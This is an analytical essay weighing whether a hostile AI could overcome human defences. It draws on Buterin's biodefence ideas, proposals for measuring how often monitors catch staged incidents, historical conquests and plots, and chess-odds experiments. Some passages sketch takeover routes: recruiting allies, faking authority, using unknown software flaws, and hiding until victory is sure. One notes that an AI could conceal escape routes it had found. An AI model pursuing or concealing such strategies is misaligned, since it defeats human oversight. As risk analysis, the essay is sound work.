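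Some of the obstacles an AI would face are defenses that people set up to detect and stop attacks. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, examines a well-known scenario in which an AI spreads a disease, triggers it with a chemical spray and kills most people within hours, then uses drones to hunt down the survivors. He argues that technologies already under development would make such a quick and complete victory much less realistic. Better ventilation, air filters and germ-killing ultraviolet light can greatly reduce the spread of airborne disease. With continuous testing, people could learn within hours that they were infected, or detect new viral sequences in the environment.

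Buterin's examples are useful beyond this one scenario because they don't all depend on foreseeing the attack. The common PCR test amplifies genetic sequences that its designers already know, so, like a list of known threats, it cannot detect an entirely new virus. An air filter, by contrast, removes particles whether or not anyone has identified what is in them. Defenders can often protect themselves similarly against methods they have not imagined, for example by requiring two people to approve any large payment, whatever the reason given.

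This weakens the claim that a defender working from a list must lose to a more inventive attacker. But installing air filters in the world's buildings would take many years, and an AI could choose a weapon that doesn't travel through the air. General defences close some routes of attack but don't show that none remain. Defenders also have to think of these defences and pay for them before they know they need them.

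### The charge that nothing could refute it

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain that Yudkowsky and Soares offer no testable theory. The three run Mechanize, and they write that critics say the company's work will destroy the world. They ask for a theory that makes predictions about earlier and weaker systems, and agree that it would be unreasonable to demand an actual hostile superintelligence as evidence.

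They mainly object to the claim that AIs will have alien motives. A colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office could be plotting to poison everyone, they observe, but nobody should believe it without specific evidence. The same objection applies to strategies, because it is hard to say what would count against the claim that a sufficiently inventive mind would find a way to gain power. If an AI tries and fails, a believer can say it wasn't clever enough. If nothing happens for years, a believer can say that no AI has been clever enough yet, or that a clever one is waiting.

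In online discussions of this charge, defenders have pointed out that it applies to both sides. One imagined people arguing about a fire in a house with a dog inside. Those who expect the fire to kill the dog can test their view against the view that the fire will go out, but not against the view that the fire will grow and the dog will somehow survive, because those two views predict the same things until the end. The optimist's view is therefore just as untestable against theirs. Another participant remarked that a claim isn't false just because nobody can test it in practice, but that holding such a claim with great confidence should arouse suspicion.

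Both points are correct, but the two sides can start testing the argument before any AI is able to take over the world. Barnett and colleagues argue that a long continuum separates being powerless from being able to take over the world. They place Microsoft somewhere in the middle, because nobody could easily switch it off but it could not easily conquer anyone. AIs will pass through that middle range too. If the argument from unimagined strategies is right, increasingly capable AIs should keep finding methods that competent people had looked for and missed, including some that experts would have rejected if they had read a description of them. If AIs became far more capable and experts' lists of possible strategies still covered nearly everything they did, that would seriously weaken the argument.

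For this middle range, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* proposes that researchers measure how often monitors detect a specified dangerous behaviour in time and how often people then stop it, rather than trying to estimate the chance of extinction directly. Detection is in time only if an effective response is still possible. If testers staged 100 incidents, monitors caught 80 in time and staff stopped 60 of those, the defences would have worked in 60 of the 100.

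The paper warns that results from present systems may not carry over to more capable ones. The tests also measure only how well defenders cope with behaviour that somebody has already imagined, because people design the staged incidents. A score of 60 out of 100 could greatly overstate how well defenders would cope with strategies nobody has imagined.

### Telling a story or refusing to

People who think an AI would win have no easy answer when someone asks how, because critics dispute each step of a specific story but call it evasion if they don't offer one.

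Yudkowsky and Soares told a story about an AI called Sable, and Kraus examined each obstacle it overcomes. Sable escapes because its makers ignore warning signs, such as its thinking in a language they can't read, so more cautious makers might have caught it. Better security might have prevented it from stealing a copy of itself and gaining access to biological laboratories. Other AI models could read its memory, e-mails and posts for signs of malice. Kraus also finds the setting unrealistic. Sable's makers do no real safety testing, even though it can prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, and nobody suspects an AI when Sable starts a plague that lasts for years.

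In *Resources for Part II*, from the book's online companion, Yudkowsky and Soares say that the story is not a prediction. A few choices are enough to make the whole path very unlikely, they write, even if each one seems plausible. They think the outcome is easier to predict than the path because many paths lead to it.

That is a fair defence of storytelling, and it means that refuting one story proves little by itself. But readers still need a reason to believe that other paths would succeed, and critics' reasons for rejecting each story can help them judge. If each story fails for a different local reason, such as relying on a careless guard or a weak password, a slightly different story might well succeed. The next story will probably fail too if one after another has failed for the same reason, for example because thousands of people would have to cooperate without talking. Most of Kraus's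 objections to Sable are local, but Patel's objection about authority is general, so inventing another way to steal a password would not answer it.

Other forecasters think detailed scenarios are still worth writing. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher who co-wrote the scenario Buterin criticised, discusses scenario writing as a way to find the truth in an interview that Jasmine Sun published as *daniel kokotaljo*. He and his colleagues hoped to inspire many more people to write their own. Buterin's reply shows one benefit of detail, since nobody could have proposed air filters in response to the claim that "the AI will think of something".

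*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* acknowledges that stories about future AIs often contain more detail than the evidence supports. It asks for separate evidence for each step, because showing that a failure could spread is much easier than showing that humanity could never recover from it. It also distinguishes solving technical problems from acting effectively while others respond, which takes skill at anticipating opponents, allocating resources and revising failed plans. Anyone who proposes that an AI would keep adapting to human countermeasures must explain why it would have those skills, even if they refuse to tell a story about how events would unfold.

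It is possible to explain where an ability comes from without foreseeing how it will be used. In 1997 hardly anyone could have predicted Deep Blue's next move, but IBM's engineers could explain that it would play well because it examined about 200 million positions a second, and examining more positions makes a chess program stronger. Similarly, someone who expects an AI to outmanoeuvre governments need not name the manoeuvres, but they should be able to say what in its training would teach it this skill and what weaker signs of the skill we ought to see first. "It will be superintelligent" does not answer this, since it only restates that the AI will have the skill.

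### Finding out how well people search

Because so much depends on d, measuring it would help, and people can do this for some kinds of route. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching and marking some, releasing them, and checking how many fish in the next catch are marked. Two security teams could do something similar by separately listing the ways into the same company and counting how many appear on both lists.

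Suppose the first team finds 40 ways in that work and the second finds 30. If 24 of the second team's are also on the first team's list, the second team has found 60 per cent of what the first team found. That suggests a d of about 0.6 and a total of about 50 ways in. The teams have found 46 between them, so about four remain. If the lists share only four, the second team's rate is 10 per cent and the estimated total is 300, so the teams have missed more than 200. The earlier illustration used the same two values of d, and a company could use this comparison to find out which was closer to the truth.

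A serious weakness of the method is that it overestimates d, because two teams of people share blind spots and tend to find the same things. Neither team would list a route that depended on a fact no human knows. Inventions and conquests that took whole societies by surprise provide some evidence about such routes, but only about what those societies failed to foresee.

Wolpert offers a broader reason to think that people have blind spots. He writes that all of the billions of other species that have ever lived lacked the mental abilities needed to understand reality fully. A single-celled paramecium, for example, cannot even form the idea of a question. Under Laplace's rule of succession, if all n cases so far have had the same result, the probability that the next case will too is (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2). With n in the billions, it is almost certain that humans have such gaps too.

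Wolpert rightly calls this crude. The rule treats humans as one more random sample of a species, when they differ from other species in exactly the abilities that matter. No other species had done algebra, so the same calculation would have shown that humans never would. His conclusion is still plausible on other grounds, but it gives little support for a low d in this problem. Even if people can't understand much of physics, there may be no way to take over a country by e-mail.

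He ends with a more practical suggestion, to ask minds more capable than ours, including future AIs. Here, that would mean making an AI the second team. If it searched where human experts had already looked and found many working routes they had missed, d was low. If it found almost nothing new, and more capable successors also found almost nothing, people would have grounds for raising d even for routes they could not have imagined themselves. How far they should raise it would depend on how much they trusted the AIs, because an AI that hoped to use a route one day would have a good reason not to report it.

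## What past conquests, inventions and failed plots show

Both sides of the debate cite people in history who had large ambitions and few resources. Those who expect an AI to succeed point to Spanish adventurers who brought down empires with a few hundred men of their own. Sceptics point to the atomic bomb, which one physicist thought of but only a government could build.

### Szilard's idea and Truman's bomb

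In a speech at Leicester on 11 September 1933, Ernest Rutherford, the most eminent nuclear physicist of his time, said that anyone who expected a source of power from transforming atoms was "talking moonshine". Today in Science History quotes the remark from the next day's Times. According to The New York Review of Books, Leo Szilard, a Hungarian-born physicist who had fled Nazi Germany for England, objected that even Rutherford could not know what someone else might invent. Soon afterwards, Szilard had the idea of a nuclear chain reaction while waiting to cross a street near Russell Square.

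The idea of a nuclear chain reaction relied on the neutron, an uncharged particle that James Chadwick had discovered in 1932. If a neutron split an atom and the atom gave off two more neutrons, those could split two more atoms and release four. After 80 doublings there would be about 1.2 × 10²⁴ neutrons, enough to split every atom in nearly half a kilogram of uranium.

Rutherford's remark was more sensible than it sounds. Backreaction's *Advent calendar 23* (2011), a physics blog post, explains that he was discussing reactions set off by a beam of protons, a hopelessly inefficient way to produce power. He was right about that method. But atomic nuclei repel protons and not neutrons, so his remark was weak evidence about methods that used neutrons.

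Szilard's idea had a large gap, too, because he did not know which element would behave this way or what experiments would find it. The historian Spencer Weart writes that Szilard alone had concentrated on these problems for more than five years. Chemists in Berlin who were not looking for a source of energy supplied the missing element at the end of 1938, when they discovered that neutrons split uranium. Even then, other physicists had doubts. Yudkowsky and Soares recount in *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, on their book's website, that Enrico Fermi's first response to the idea of a chain reaction was "Nuts!" Fermi explained that he meant it was a remote possibility, perhaps 10 per cent, and his colleague Isidor Rabi objected that 10 per cent is not remote.

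Timothy B. Lee, the journalist who disagreed with Cotra about robots, points out in Understanding AI's *The AI safety debate is focusing on the wrong threats* (May 2023) that Szilard did not make a bomb at home and use it to rule the world. Instead, he wrote a letter about atomic weapons for Albert Einstein to sign and send to President Franklin Roosevelt. The Manhattan Project that followed employed tens of thousands of people and cost billions of dollars, and President Harry Truman decided how to use the bombs. Szilard came to oppose their use, according to Physics World's *Leo Szilard*. Lee expects that an AI with an idea for a new weapon would need the same kind of help, and would find it hard to get if it wanted to keep control of the weapon.

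Szilard used only human tools: an idea, a letter and Einstein's signature. He doesn't deserve all the credit for the result, because physicists in several countries saw that a bomb might be possible within months of the discovery of fission in Berlin. Still, few letters have had a larger effect, and he gained no power from it. His case suggests that an AI limited to human tools would find it much easier to get a new weapon built than to command it.

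In the discussion under his essay at Understanding AI, Lee imagined an AI that had a trillion dollars and the equivalent of a million remote workers and set out to build an army. A large factory would need a permit, and local officials would want to meet the chief executive. The factory workers would realise what they were making, and some would report it. Building on a remote island would first require ports and airfields, and scattered secret workshops could make small arms but not the heavy equipment for a global war.

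The Manhattan Project shows that a large project can be kept secret. Most of its workers did not know what they were building, and the public learned of the bomb only when Truman announced its use. But the project was backed by a government that could seize land, censor the press and imprison people who talked. To keep a project equally secret, an AI would have to manage without those powers or work for somebody who had them.

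### Three conquerors with small armies

In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2020) describes three commanders who won without god-like technology. He uses them to challenge a simple model of AI takeover, in which an AI starts in a laboratory with almost nothing and so would need such technology to become stronger than the rest of the world combined.

| Commander | Europeans under his command | Opponents | What he took |
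|---|---|---|---|
| Hernán Cortés, 1519–21 | About 500 at first, with 13 horses and a few cannons | An empire of several million people, with over 200,000 in its capital | Tenochtitlan, the Aztec capital |
| Francisco Pizarro, from 1532 | 168 at first | A still larger empire, with about 40,000 soldiers near the emperor | The emperor, then Cuzco, the Inca capital |
| Afonso de Albuquerque, 1506–13 | Usually about 1,000 | States around the Indian Ocean, some with more cannons than he had | A string of strategic ports |

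The figures are Kokotajlo's, except for the Inca army, which comes from Macmillan's *Spanish Conquest of the Aztec and Inca Empires*, a textbook chapter.

Cortés had no secure base. His expedition was illegal, and the Spanish governor sent a force twice the size of his to arrest him. By then he was holding the Aztec emperor hostage. He left 200 men on guard, marched to the coast, defeated the new arrivals and took the survivors into his army. When Tenochtitlan rose against him, he fought his way out with heavy losses, took shelter with the Tlaxcalans, who resented Aztec rule, and came back the next year with an enormous allied army. Pizarro asked for a peaceful meeting with the Inca emperor, Atahualpa, and seized him when he came.

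Kokotajlo accepts that European technology was better, but not that it was overwhelming. The Spaniards' guns took about two minutes to reload, and many of the men swapped their metal armour for Aztec cloth armour, which was more comfortable and almost as good. He doubts that 500 local warriors could have taken over Mexico if Cortés had given them all his equipment, trained them to use it and left, even though they would have known the country far better. He concludes that the Europeans also had better strategy and diplomacy, which he attributes to experience. Spain had already conquered the Canary Islands, the Portuguese had spent a century seizing ports around Africa, and Pizarro could copy Cortés.

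In a talk later that year, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo described military takeover as "a diplomatic process in which you convince people to obey you". A conqueror doesn't have to defeat everyone at once, because each victory brings allies for the next battle. An AI might do the same by advising one side in a conflict until that side had won and was in practice taking the AI's orders. Kokotajlo thinks this might need no new physical technology, only better software for things like drones, hacking, intelligence and propaganda.

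### Allies, disease and weapons

Cortés began with an extreme disadvantage in resources, but he had overcome most of it before the decisive battle, the final assault on Tenochtitlan. By Kokotajlo's figures, he had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local allies by then, which made Spaniards roughly one per cent of his army. The Aztecs had between 80,000 and 300,000 warriors, so the two sides may have been about equal in number.

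Many historians now reject the usual account of the Spanish conquest. In *Exorcising the Ghosts of Prescott from Conquest Historiography*, a review of eight recent books, Dyck (2024) calls it "misleading" to ask how a small group of Spaniards defeated massive empires. The Tlaxcalans and others joined the Spaniards to serve their own political ends, and local leaders often proposed the alliances themselves. The historian Matthew Restall sees the conquest as in many respects a civil war among native peoples, according to Publishers Weekly's review of his book *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*.

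This undermines the picture of 500 brilliant men outwitting millions, but it weakens Kokotajlo's argument less, because he already gives alliances a central place. The Tlaxcalans thought they were using Cortés, but the Spaniards later broke their treaties with them and ruled the whole region. People who invite a capable AI into their quarrels could make the same mistake. Still, the historians make the opportunity look rarer, because Cortés arrived in a region where tens of thousands of armed men already wanted to bring down its strongest power.

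Disease is the most common alternative explanation. Another textbook chapter, Macmillan's *Spaniards Conquer Indian Empires*, gives the smallpox epidemic in Tenochtitlan equal weight with military resources and strategy as a cause of the city's fall. After readers raised the point, Kokotajlo added a caveat that small forces can win in this way at least "in times of chaos & disruption", but he withdrew it after reading three long histories. In comments on the EA Forum, he noted that smallpox arrived after Cortés had taken the emperor hostage, that it also struck Cortés's allies, and that Cortés still had to fight a huge army to take the city. He also estimated that disease cannot have cut the empires' strength by more than 90 per cent. If so, a force that beat an opponent 10,000 times its size in effect beat one 1,000 times its size, which is still remarkable. A critic replied that a society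 that loses nine-tenths of its people hardly has a chain of command left, so its strength falls by much more than nine-tenths.

Kokotajlo's best evidence that disease wasn't essential is Afonso, who had no epidemic to help him. But Afonso also took the least, since he wanted ports rather than whole empires. According to *Challenging the Idea of European Military Prowess in the Age of Expansion*, StrategyPage's review of a book by the political scientist Jason Sharman, Europeans before about 1800 created notable land empires only in the Americas, where disease was more decisive than military superiority. In Africa and Asia they mostly held small coastal footholds. Sharman argues in *Myths of military revolution* that before industrialisation Europeans expanded by winning local allies and, above all, by deferring to powerful non-Western states.

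European trading companies that deferred to Asian rulers are perhaps a closer precedent for AI than the conquerors are. A company that needed a ruler's permission to trade was in much the same position as an AI whose employer can close its accounts. Europeans later dominated much of Asia, once they had industrial weapons and transport. An AI limited to human tools would have no comparable new technology.

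Historians disagree about how much weapons mattered. Restall thinks the long steel sword did more than guns or horses, but *Heroics of social climbing cowboys*, a review in Times Higher Education, argues that he plays down Spanish weaponry too much. Lee thinks the Europeans' big advantage, apart from the diseases they brought, was their modern weapons. He argues that they were no cleverer than the people they conquered and would have needed decades to make a gun without the tools they had brought.

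An AI confined to human tools would therefore have some of the conquistadors' advantages and lack others. It could look for allies among people who already had a grievance and an army. The closest precedent is probably the Battle of Plassey in 1757, where Robert Clive, an officer of the British East India Company, won with about 3,000 soldiers against perhaps 50,000. He had secretly agreed to make Mir Jafar, one of the enemy's commanders, ruler of Bengal, and Mir Jafar kept his troops out of the fighting. An AI could negotiate such a deal by e-mail, but Clive's promise was credible because he had an army in the field and a rich company behind him. Cortés and Pizarro likewise claimed to speak for a great king, which Kokotajlo thinks may have been crucial in getting them an audience. An AI would have to borrow or fake such authority.

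The AI would have no plague to help it unless it got one made, and by assumption its opponents could build any weapon it had. Its nearest equivalent to the steel sword might be software flaws that only it knew about, although defenders can repair a flaw once they have seen it used.

The advantage of experience is harder to judge. An AI can learn from accounts of every recorded coup and conquest, but so can the people guarding against it. Pizarro was able to capture the Inca emperor Atahualpa partly because Atahualpa had apparently never heard how Cortés seized the Aztec emperor a dozen years earlier. A modern government would hear of a similar attempt abroad within hours. Japan's rulers already knew by the 1850s what Western powers had done in China, and the country modernised fast enough to stay independent.

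### Giving orders from a prison cell

An AI confined to a computer has no soldiers, so jailed crime bosses may be a closer precedent than conquerors. Yudkowsky and Soares cite such bosses in the online companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Charles "Lucky" Luciano, imprisoned in New York in 1936, kept control of his Mafia family by sending orders to deputies, first Vito Genovese and then Frank Costello. They commanded captains and gunmen who already made their living from the family's rackets and knew how it dealt with disobedience. Luciano had helped build that organisation while he was free.

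The Primeiro Comando da Capital, a Brazilian gang, comes closer to starting from nothing, because prisoners founded it inside a São Paulo jail in 1993. By May 2006 its jailed leaders could set off attacks on the police and revolts in dozens of prisons, largely by mobile phone. But the founders had recruited men they lived with. Members who left prison also had a strong reason to stay loyal, because those who expected to return would then be within the gang's reach. A helper hired by an AI would usually have much less to fear if they stopped answering its messages.

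Lee thinks an AI would struggle most to recruit loyal accomplices. It might trick gullible people into sending money, but it would need people who would work with it for months or years and hide this from their friends and families. He finds it hard to see how something that has no friends and can't meet anyone in person would inspire such loyalty. One of his readers answered that it could take over an existing organisation. Workers in an Amazon warehouse pack whatever the computer tells them to, so an AI that controlled the computer could use their labour without needing their loyalty. Lee found the example interesting but could not see how anyone would get from there to ruling the world. The warehouse staff would stop obeying as soon as someone told them what had happened, whereas Luciano's men knew whose orders they were following.

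### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday sect, had much of what an AI would lack at the start. Its devoted followers would keep secrets and kill on their leader's orders. Estimates from the time put its membership in the tens of thousands and its wealth at up to a billion dollars, and it had its own scientists and laboratories. Bleek, in *CNS Issue Brief*, calls its biological weapons programme the most extensive ever uncovered outside a government.

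Aum Shinrikyo's biological weapons programme failed. According to The Strategist's *Aum Shinrikyo’s legacy of toxic terror*, the sect turned to violence after it failed to gain influence through elections. In 1990 it sprayed botulinum toxin from trucks near American bases, the Imperial Palace and Japan's parliament, but its crude production methods had made the toxin harmless, and nobody noticed. It then switched to anthrax and released spores over a neighbourhood in 1993. Some pets and birds died and residents complained about the smell, but no people were hurt.

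Aum did better with chemicals. On 20 March 1995, its members released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo underground, killing thirteen people and injuring more than 5,500, according to Jean Pascal Zanders in *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, led a team that interviewed key members of the sect, some of them on death row. In CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), he explains that a trained chemist can follow a recipe, while growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel". *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012) examines the sect's difficulties with both kinds of weapon in more detail.

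Sceptics can fairly cite Aum as evidence that money, scientists and written instructions are not enough. Someone who expects a superintelligence to succeed can reply that Aum's biologists were not very good, and that a better mind would have seen what was wrong with their methods. Danzig's emphasis on hands-on skill favours the sceptics, because an AI with only human tools would need someone else to supply that skill. It could direct a skilled microbiologist, but would then depend on that person's ability and silence.

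Bleek notes that repeated failures did not dissuade Aum, and because nobody noticed the attacks of 1990, they did not alert the authorities either. Worryingly, a patient attacker can make several attempts if people notice nothing worse than a bad smell. But Aum's one great success destroyed the sect as a force. The attack killed people without bringing Aum any closer to ruling them, and police raided its buildings within two days and arrested its leader within two months.

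### Forgotten failures

Even Aum is known mainly for the attack that worked. NTI's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* observes that its failed biological programme had received far less attention than its chemical attacks, presumably in part because there was less information about it. The same bias affects most of the other cases, since adventurers who seize empires are written about more than those who die trying.

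Failed predictions pose a similar problem, except that people remember the errors. Suppose, using invented figures, that eminent scientists declare 100 things impossible and are wrong about five. If people remember three of the mistakes but only two of the 95 correct statements, most of the famous pronouncements will be wrong, even though the scientists were right 95 per cent of the time. Rutherford's dismissal of atomic power as "moonshine" is one of the remembered mistakes, while physicists who correctly dismissed free-energy machines are rarely quoted.

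The conquistadors' records make the bias worse. Restall and Fernández-Armesto (2013), in *Los conquistadores*, explain that much of what survives began as petitions to the king for offices and pensions. Each writer had a reason to play up his own daring and leave out the Africans and native peoples who fought beside him. So the records exaggerate how much even the successful conquests owed to a few exceptional men.

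Kokotajlo denies that he chose his cases to fit his argument. He started with Cortés and Pizarro, predicted that there would be similar stories from the same period, and found Afonso after about 20 minutes of searching. The Aztec and Inca empires were also the two largest in the Americas, so he was not leaving out a long list of others that the Spaniards failed to conquer. This is a reasonable defence against the charge that he picked three flukes from all of history, but he was searching for successes. When asked at his talk about failed conquistadors, he guessed off the cuff that between six and twelve parties had wandered around the Americas and died of starvation or something similar. Two successes and six to twelve failures would mean a success rate between one in seven and one in four. That is high for attempts to conquer an empire, but most of those parties never found an empire to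 conquer.

A fair sample would consist of attempts chosen without regard to how they ended. For the conquistadors, a historian could take every licence to invade and conquer that the Spanish Crown issued to expedition leaders, and record the men and weapons each holder started with, the allies he found and what he held ten years later. This would still leave out illegal expeditions, including Cortés's. For predictions, one could check every claim of impossibility published in a scientific journal over a few years. Plots are the hardest to sample, because court records contain the plotters who got caught, and an attack that nobody noticed, like Aum's in 1990, leaves no record unless someone confesses.

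Without such a sample, we cannot use the cases to estimate how often a clever actor with few resources wins, but they do show that it can happen. Kokotajlo was arguing against the idea that a small force must start out stronger than everyone else combined, and a single counterexample is enough for that, however unusual it is. But whether Cortés was one of ten such men or one of ten thousand matters a great deal to anyone who wants to put a probability on an AI doing the same.

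Some comparisons between attempts by similar people count against Kokotajlo's view that experience made the difference. Pedro de Alvarado had fought under Cortés in Mexico and led the invasion of Guatemala, so he had as much experience of conquest as almost anyone. In 1534 he set out to take the northern part of the Inca empire. Many of his party died in the snow of the Andes, and he discovered that a rival Spaniard had already founded a city in the region. Dyck notes that most histories of the conquest of Peru mention this expedition only in passing.

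In 1536, Gonzalo Jiménez de Quesada, a 27-year-old lawyer, led about 800 Spaniards into the interior of what is now Colombia. Only about a quarter of them survived the journey, but they reached the Muisca, who had no central ruler, and he played their chiefs off against one another. In two years he collected some 200,000 pesos of gold and nearly 2,000 emeralds without losing a man in battle. In 1569, now an experienced conqueror, he tried again elsewhere in Colombia. Nearly 500 Spaniards, hundreds of Africans and 1,500 native people died on that expedition, and he ended his life in debt.

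## How far skill makes up for missing resources: chess at odds

Chess players can repeat an unequal contest as often as they like, whereas the conquest of Mexico cannot be rerun with half as many Spaniards. In a game at odds, the stronger player starts without one or more pieces, while the opponent has a full set. At "queen odds", the missing piece is the queen, the most powerful one. By the usual count, a queen is worth nine points, a rook five, a bishop or knight three and a pawn one. Since ratings measure the players' skill, the results show how much skill it takes to make up for a given resource disadvantage.

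Both sides of the AI debate cite such games. Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, compared humanity fighting a superhuman AI to an amateur playing a grandmaster. He saw no point in discussing the details of the fight because the weaker side cannot expect to win. Yudkowsky similarly predicts a win without predicting the moves. Sceptics answer that an amateur can beat a grandmaster who gives up enough pieces.

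Chess ratings use the Elo system, which turns the gap between two ratings into a forecast. If a win counts as one point and a draw as half a point, the weaker player's expected score in a game is:

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(gap ÷ 400))

A player's expected score is a half against an equally rated opponent and 1 ÷ 11, or about 9 per cent, against one rated 400 points higher. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal estimated their own rating at about 1100 and gave 3549 for the chess program Stockfish 14. The gap of 2,449 points is 6.12 times 400, and 10 to the power of 6.12 is about 1.3 million, so titotal could expect to score about one point in 1.3 million games. The formula is crude for gaps this large, and titotal thought the true chance was even lower, roughly the chance of stumbling on a bug in the program.

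### An extra queen against Stockfish

In 2023 titotal played full-strength Stockfish with some of its pieces removed. titotal won nine games out of ten with an extra queen, and split the first four games evenly with two extra bishops. With an extra rook, titotal lost about 20 games in a row before drawing one, and needed about 30 more to win one, a success rate of about 2 per cent. titotal lost every game with an extra knight.

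titotal tried to avoid obvious blunders and exchange pieces at every opportunity. With an extra queen, titotal began with 39 points of material against 30, or 30 per cent more. Once both sides had lost their bishops and knights, the count was 27 against 18, or 50 per cent more, and Stockfish had fewer pieces left to set traps with. An extra rook helped much less because a rook starts in a corner and usually does little until late in the game, so until then titotal was in effect playing Stockfish on equal terms.

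A player would normally need a rating of about 3,900 to score 90 per cent against Stockfish, so the queen was worth about 2,800 rating points to titotal. The figure for two bishops is much less certain, because an even split over four games is consistent with a true win rate anywhere from 7 to 93 per cent.

titotal concluded that some resource disadvantages are too large for any intelligence to overcome. Miles's reasoning would have made it "obvious" that Stockfish could win without its queen, and it couldn't. If people caught a hostile AI early, they might have the world's armies on their side while the AI still depended on them for electricity. titotal also suggested that a less intelligent AI working with people might defeat a much more intelligent one working against them.

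The essay acknowledges that the experiment gives very little indication of what would count as an extra queen in a real conflict. One reader objected to the words "caught early", arguing that detecting a deceptive AI is itself a contest of intelligence and that a clever AI would hide until it was sure of winning. Chess has no such stage, because both players know from the first move that they are opponents.

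A material advantage is also worth more to players who know how to use it. titotal quotes Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who has played many odds games with students. Kaufman estimated that an extra knight is worth about 1,000 rating points to someone near international master level, the title below grandmaster, but perhaps 50 to an average eight-year-old, who will soon lose a piece anyway. If this carries over to AI, a government with overwhelming resources but poor judgement about how to use them is less safe than its resources suggest.

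### Building an engine that expects mistakes

Stockfish was a poor choice for measuring what skill can do at odds, because it looks for the move that works best against the best replies. When it is a queen down, every move loses to the best replies, so its method does little to identify the move a person would find hardest to answer.

*Search-contempt* (Joshi, 2025) reports that until 2023, even the top engines could not consistently beat players rated above 2000 when giving odds. Playing a knight down against grandmasters, the engine Komodo had won three games, drawn eight and lost ten. Then volunteers began adapting Leela Chess Zero, a free program modelled on Google DeepMind's AlphaZero, which had learned chess by playing against itself.

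Leela Chess Zero's developers first tried a setting called contempt, which makes the program treat its opponent as weaker than itself. This worked fairly well when the program started without a knight, but it played worse with more pieces missing. *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024) reports that the program's network, which judges positions, "seemed to hallucinate" missing bishops back onto the board. The network had learned from ordinary games, in which such positions hardly ever occur.

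The next step was to train new networks on odds games. In the training games, the contempt version played a knight down against an engine that emulated strong human play (Marcogio9, 2024, *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games*). Leela needed an opponent that made human mistakes so that it could learn which traps people fall into. Weakening an ordinary engine would not have produced one. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) points out that an engine can win and lose as often as a person without playing the moves a person would play.

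Joshi then changed how the program searches. Leela explores possible moves and replies one position at a time, and the longer it searches, the better the replies it finds for its opponent. It may find a good trap, then search further, find the one way out, and reject the trap because it predicts that the opponent will escape. Joshi's version stops refining its forecast of the opponent's replies after a short search but keeps searching for its own best moves. He tested both versions at queen odds against the same opponent.

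| Positions examined per move | Win rate, ordinary search | Win rate, Joshi's search |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

With ordinary search, searching 20,000 positions instead of 800 made the results worse, because the program was getting better at playing a perfect opponent and its real opponents were not perfect. Joshi reports that his change added about 150 rating points against people online.

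### Results against strong players

The new networks soon beat grandmasters. In an unofficial match in 2024 against Aleksandr Lenderman, Leela played without a knight and won 14 games, drew two and lost two. In January 2025 Fabiano Caruana, then ranked second in the world, played a set of nine fast games with an extra knight and lost 8.5 to 0.5.

Hikaru Nakamura, who was ranked second a few months later, did slightly better. McShane (2025), in *Man and machine*, his chess column for the Spectator, reports that Nakamura lost 14–2 despite starting with an extra knight. McShane writes that computers had already advanced in ordinary chess "to the point where scoring two points out of 16 counts as an achievement". Nakamura's score was also good for knight odds. Kaufman (2025), in *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!*, reports that other players in the world's top 50 had scored 4 per cent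 in 80 games against the same version of the program, without winning any. Kaufman helps to run the project, and the programs play on his home computers.

The table gives Leela's record at several handicaps. "3 min + 2 s" means the human starts with three minutes and gains two seconds with each move.

| Leela plays without | Human's time | Opponent | Leela's wins, draws and losses |
|---|---|---|---|
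| A knight | 60 min + 30 s | Joel Benjamin, grandmaster | 1, 5, 2 |
| A knight | 3 min + 2 s | Hikaru Nakamura | 13, 2, 1 |
| A rook | 3 min + 2 s | Hikaru Nakamura | 7, 5, 2 |
| A rook | 90 min + 30 s | Players in Jerusalem, average rating 2166 | 18, 8, 5 |
| A queen | 1 min | Online players with one-minute ratings above 3000 | 338, 50, 58 |

The Jerusalem games are the best evidence about slow chess. On 29 November 2025, strong players met at a club in the city and played Leela under supervision, with prize money for wins and draws. Most of them moved pieces on real boards and entered each move online when they were ready. Leela scored 22 points out of 31, or 71 per cent, against opponents whose ratings averaged 2166. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* puts the program's performance rating, the rating that would normally produce such a score, at 2321. The Elo formula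 gives the same figure, since a 71 per cent score corresponds to a lead of about 155 points.

With only 31 games, chance alone means the true figure could be anywhere from about 2220 to 2460. The humans were also probably better than their ratings, since 12 of the 17 who played at rook odds were between 12 and 23 years old, and young players often improve faster than their ratings rise. Even so, a program on a home computer performed like a strong master while playing up to a dozen games at once, each without one of its rooks.

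In March 2026 Kaufman offered $300 to the first titled player to outscore Leela over 30 consecutive fast games, with Leela playing without its queen and the human without one knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that Leela scored over 86 per cent in the first 300 games against grandmasters and international masters, at three minutes each. Kaufman then let players add a second per move. Several days later Jeffery Xiong, one of the world's best fast players, won by 20 to 14, after losing more games than he won on his first day. No other player even tied with Leela. On 21 March the project opened a second challenge, with both of Leela's knights missing and no added seconds. Kaufman expected it would again take a player of about Xiong's strength to win.

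### How Leela wins and how it loses

One participant in an online discussion of the March challenge remarked that a program in Leela's position can't win, or even draw, unless the human makes a mistake, because good play would turn the extra material into a win. Leela therefore makes good play difficult by avoiding exchanges and keeping the board crowded. In the games without a queen, it often steered toward closed positions, where the pawns block one another and a player can't easily make progress without giving back material. The grandmaster Matthew Sadler wrote in 2024 that playing the best moves matters much less at odds than keeping up the tension, even if that means sacrificing a couple of pawns when already a knight down.

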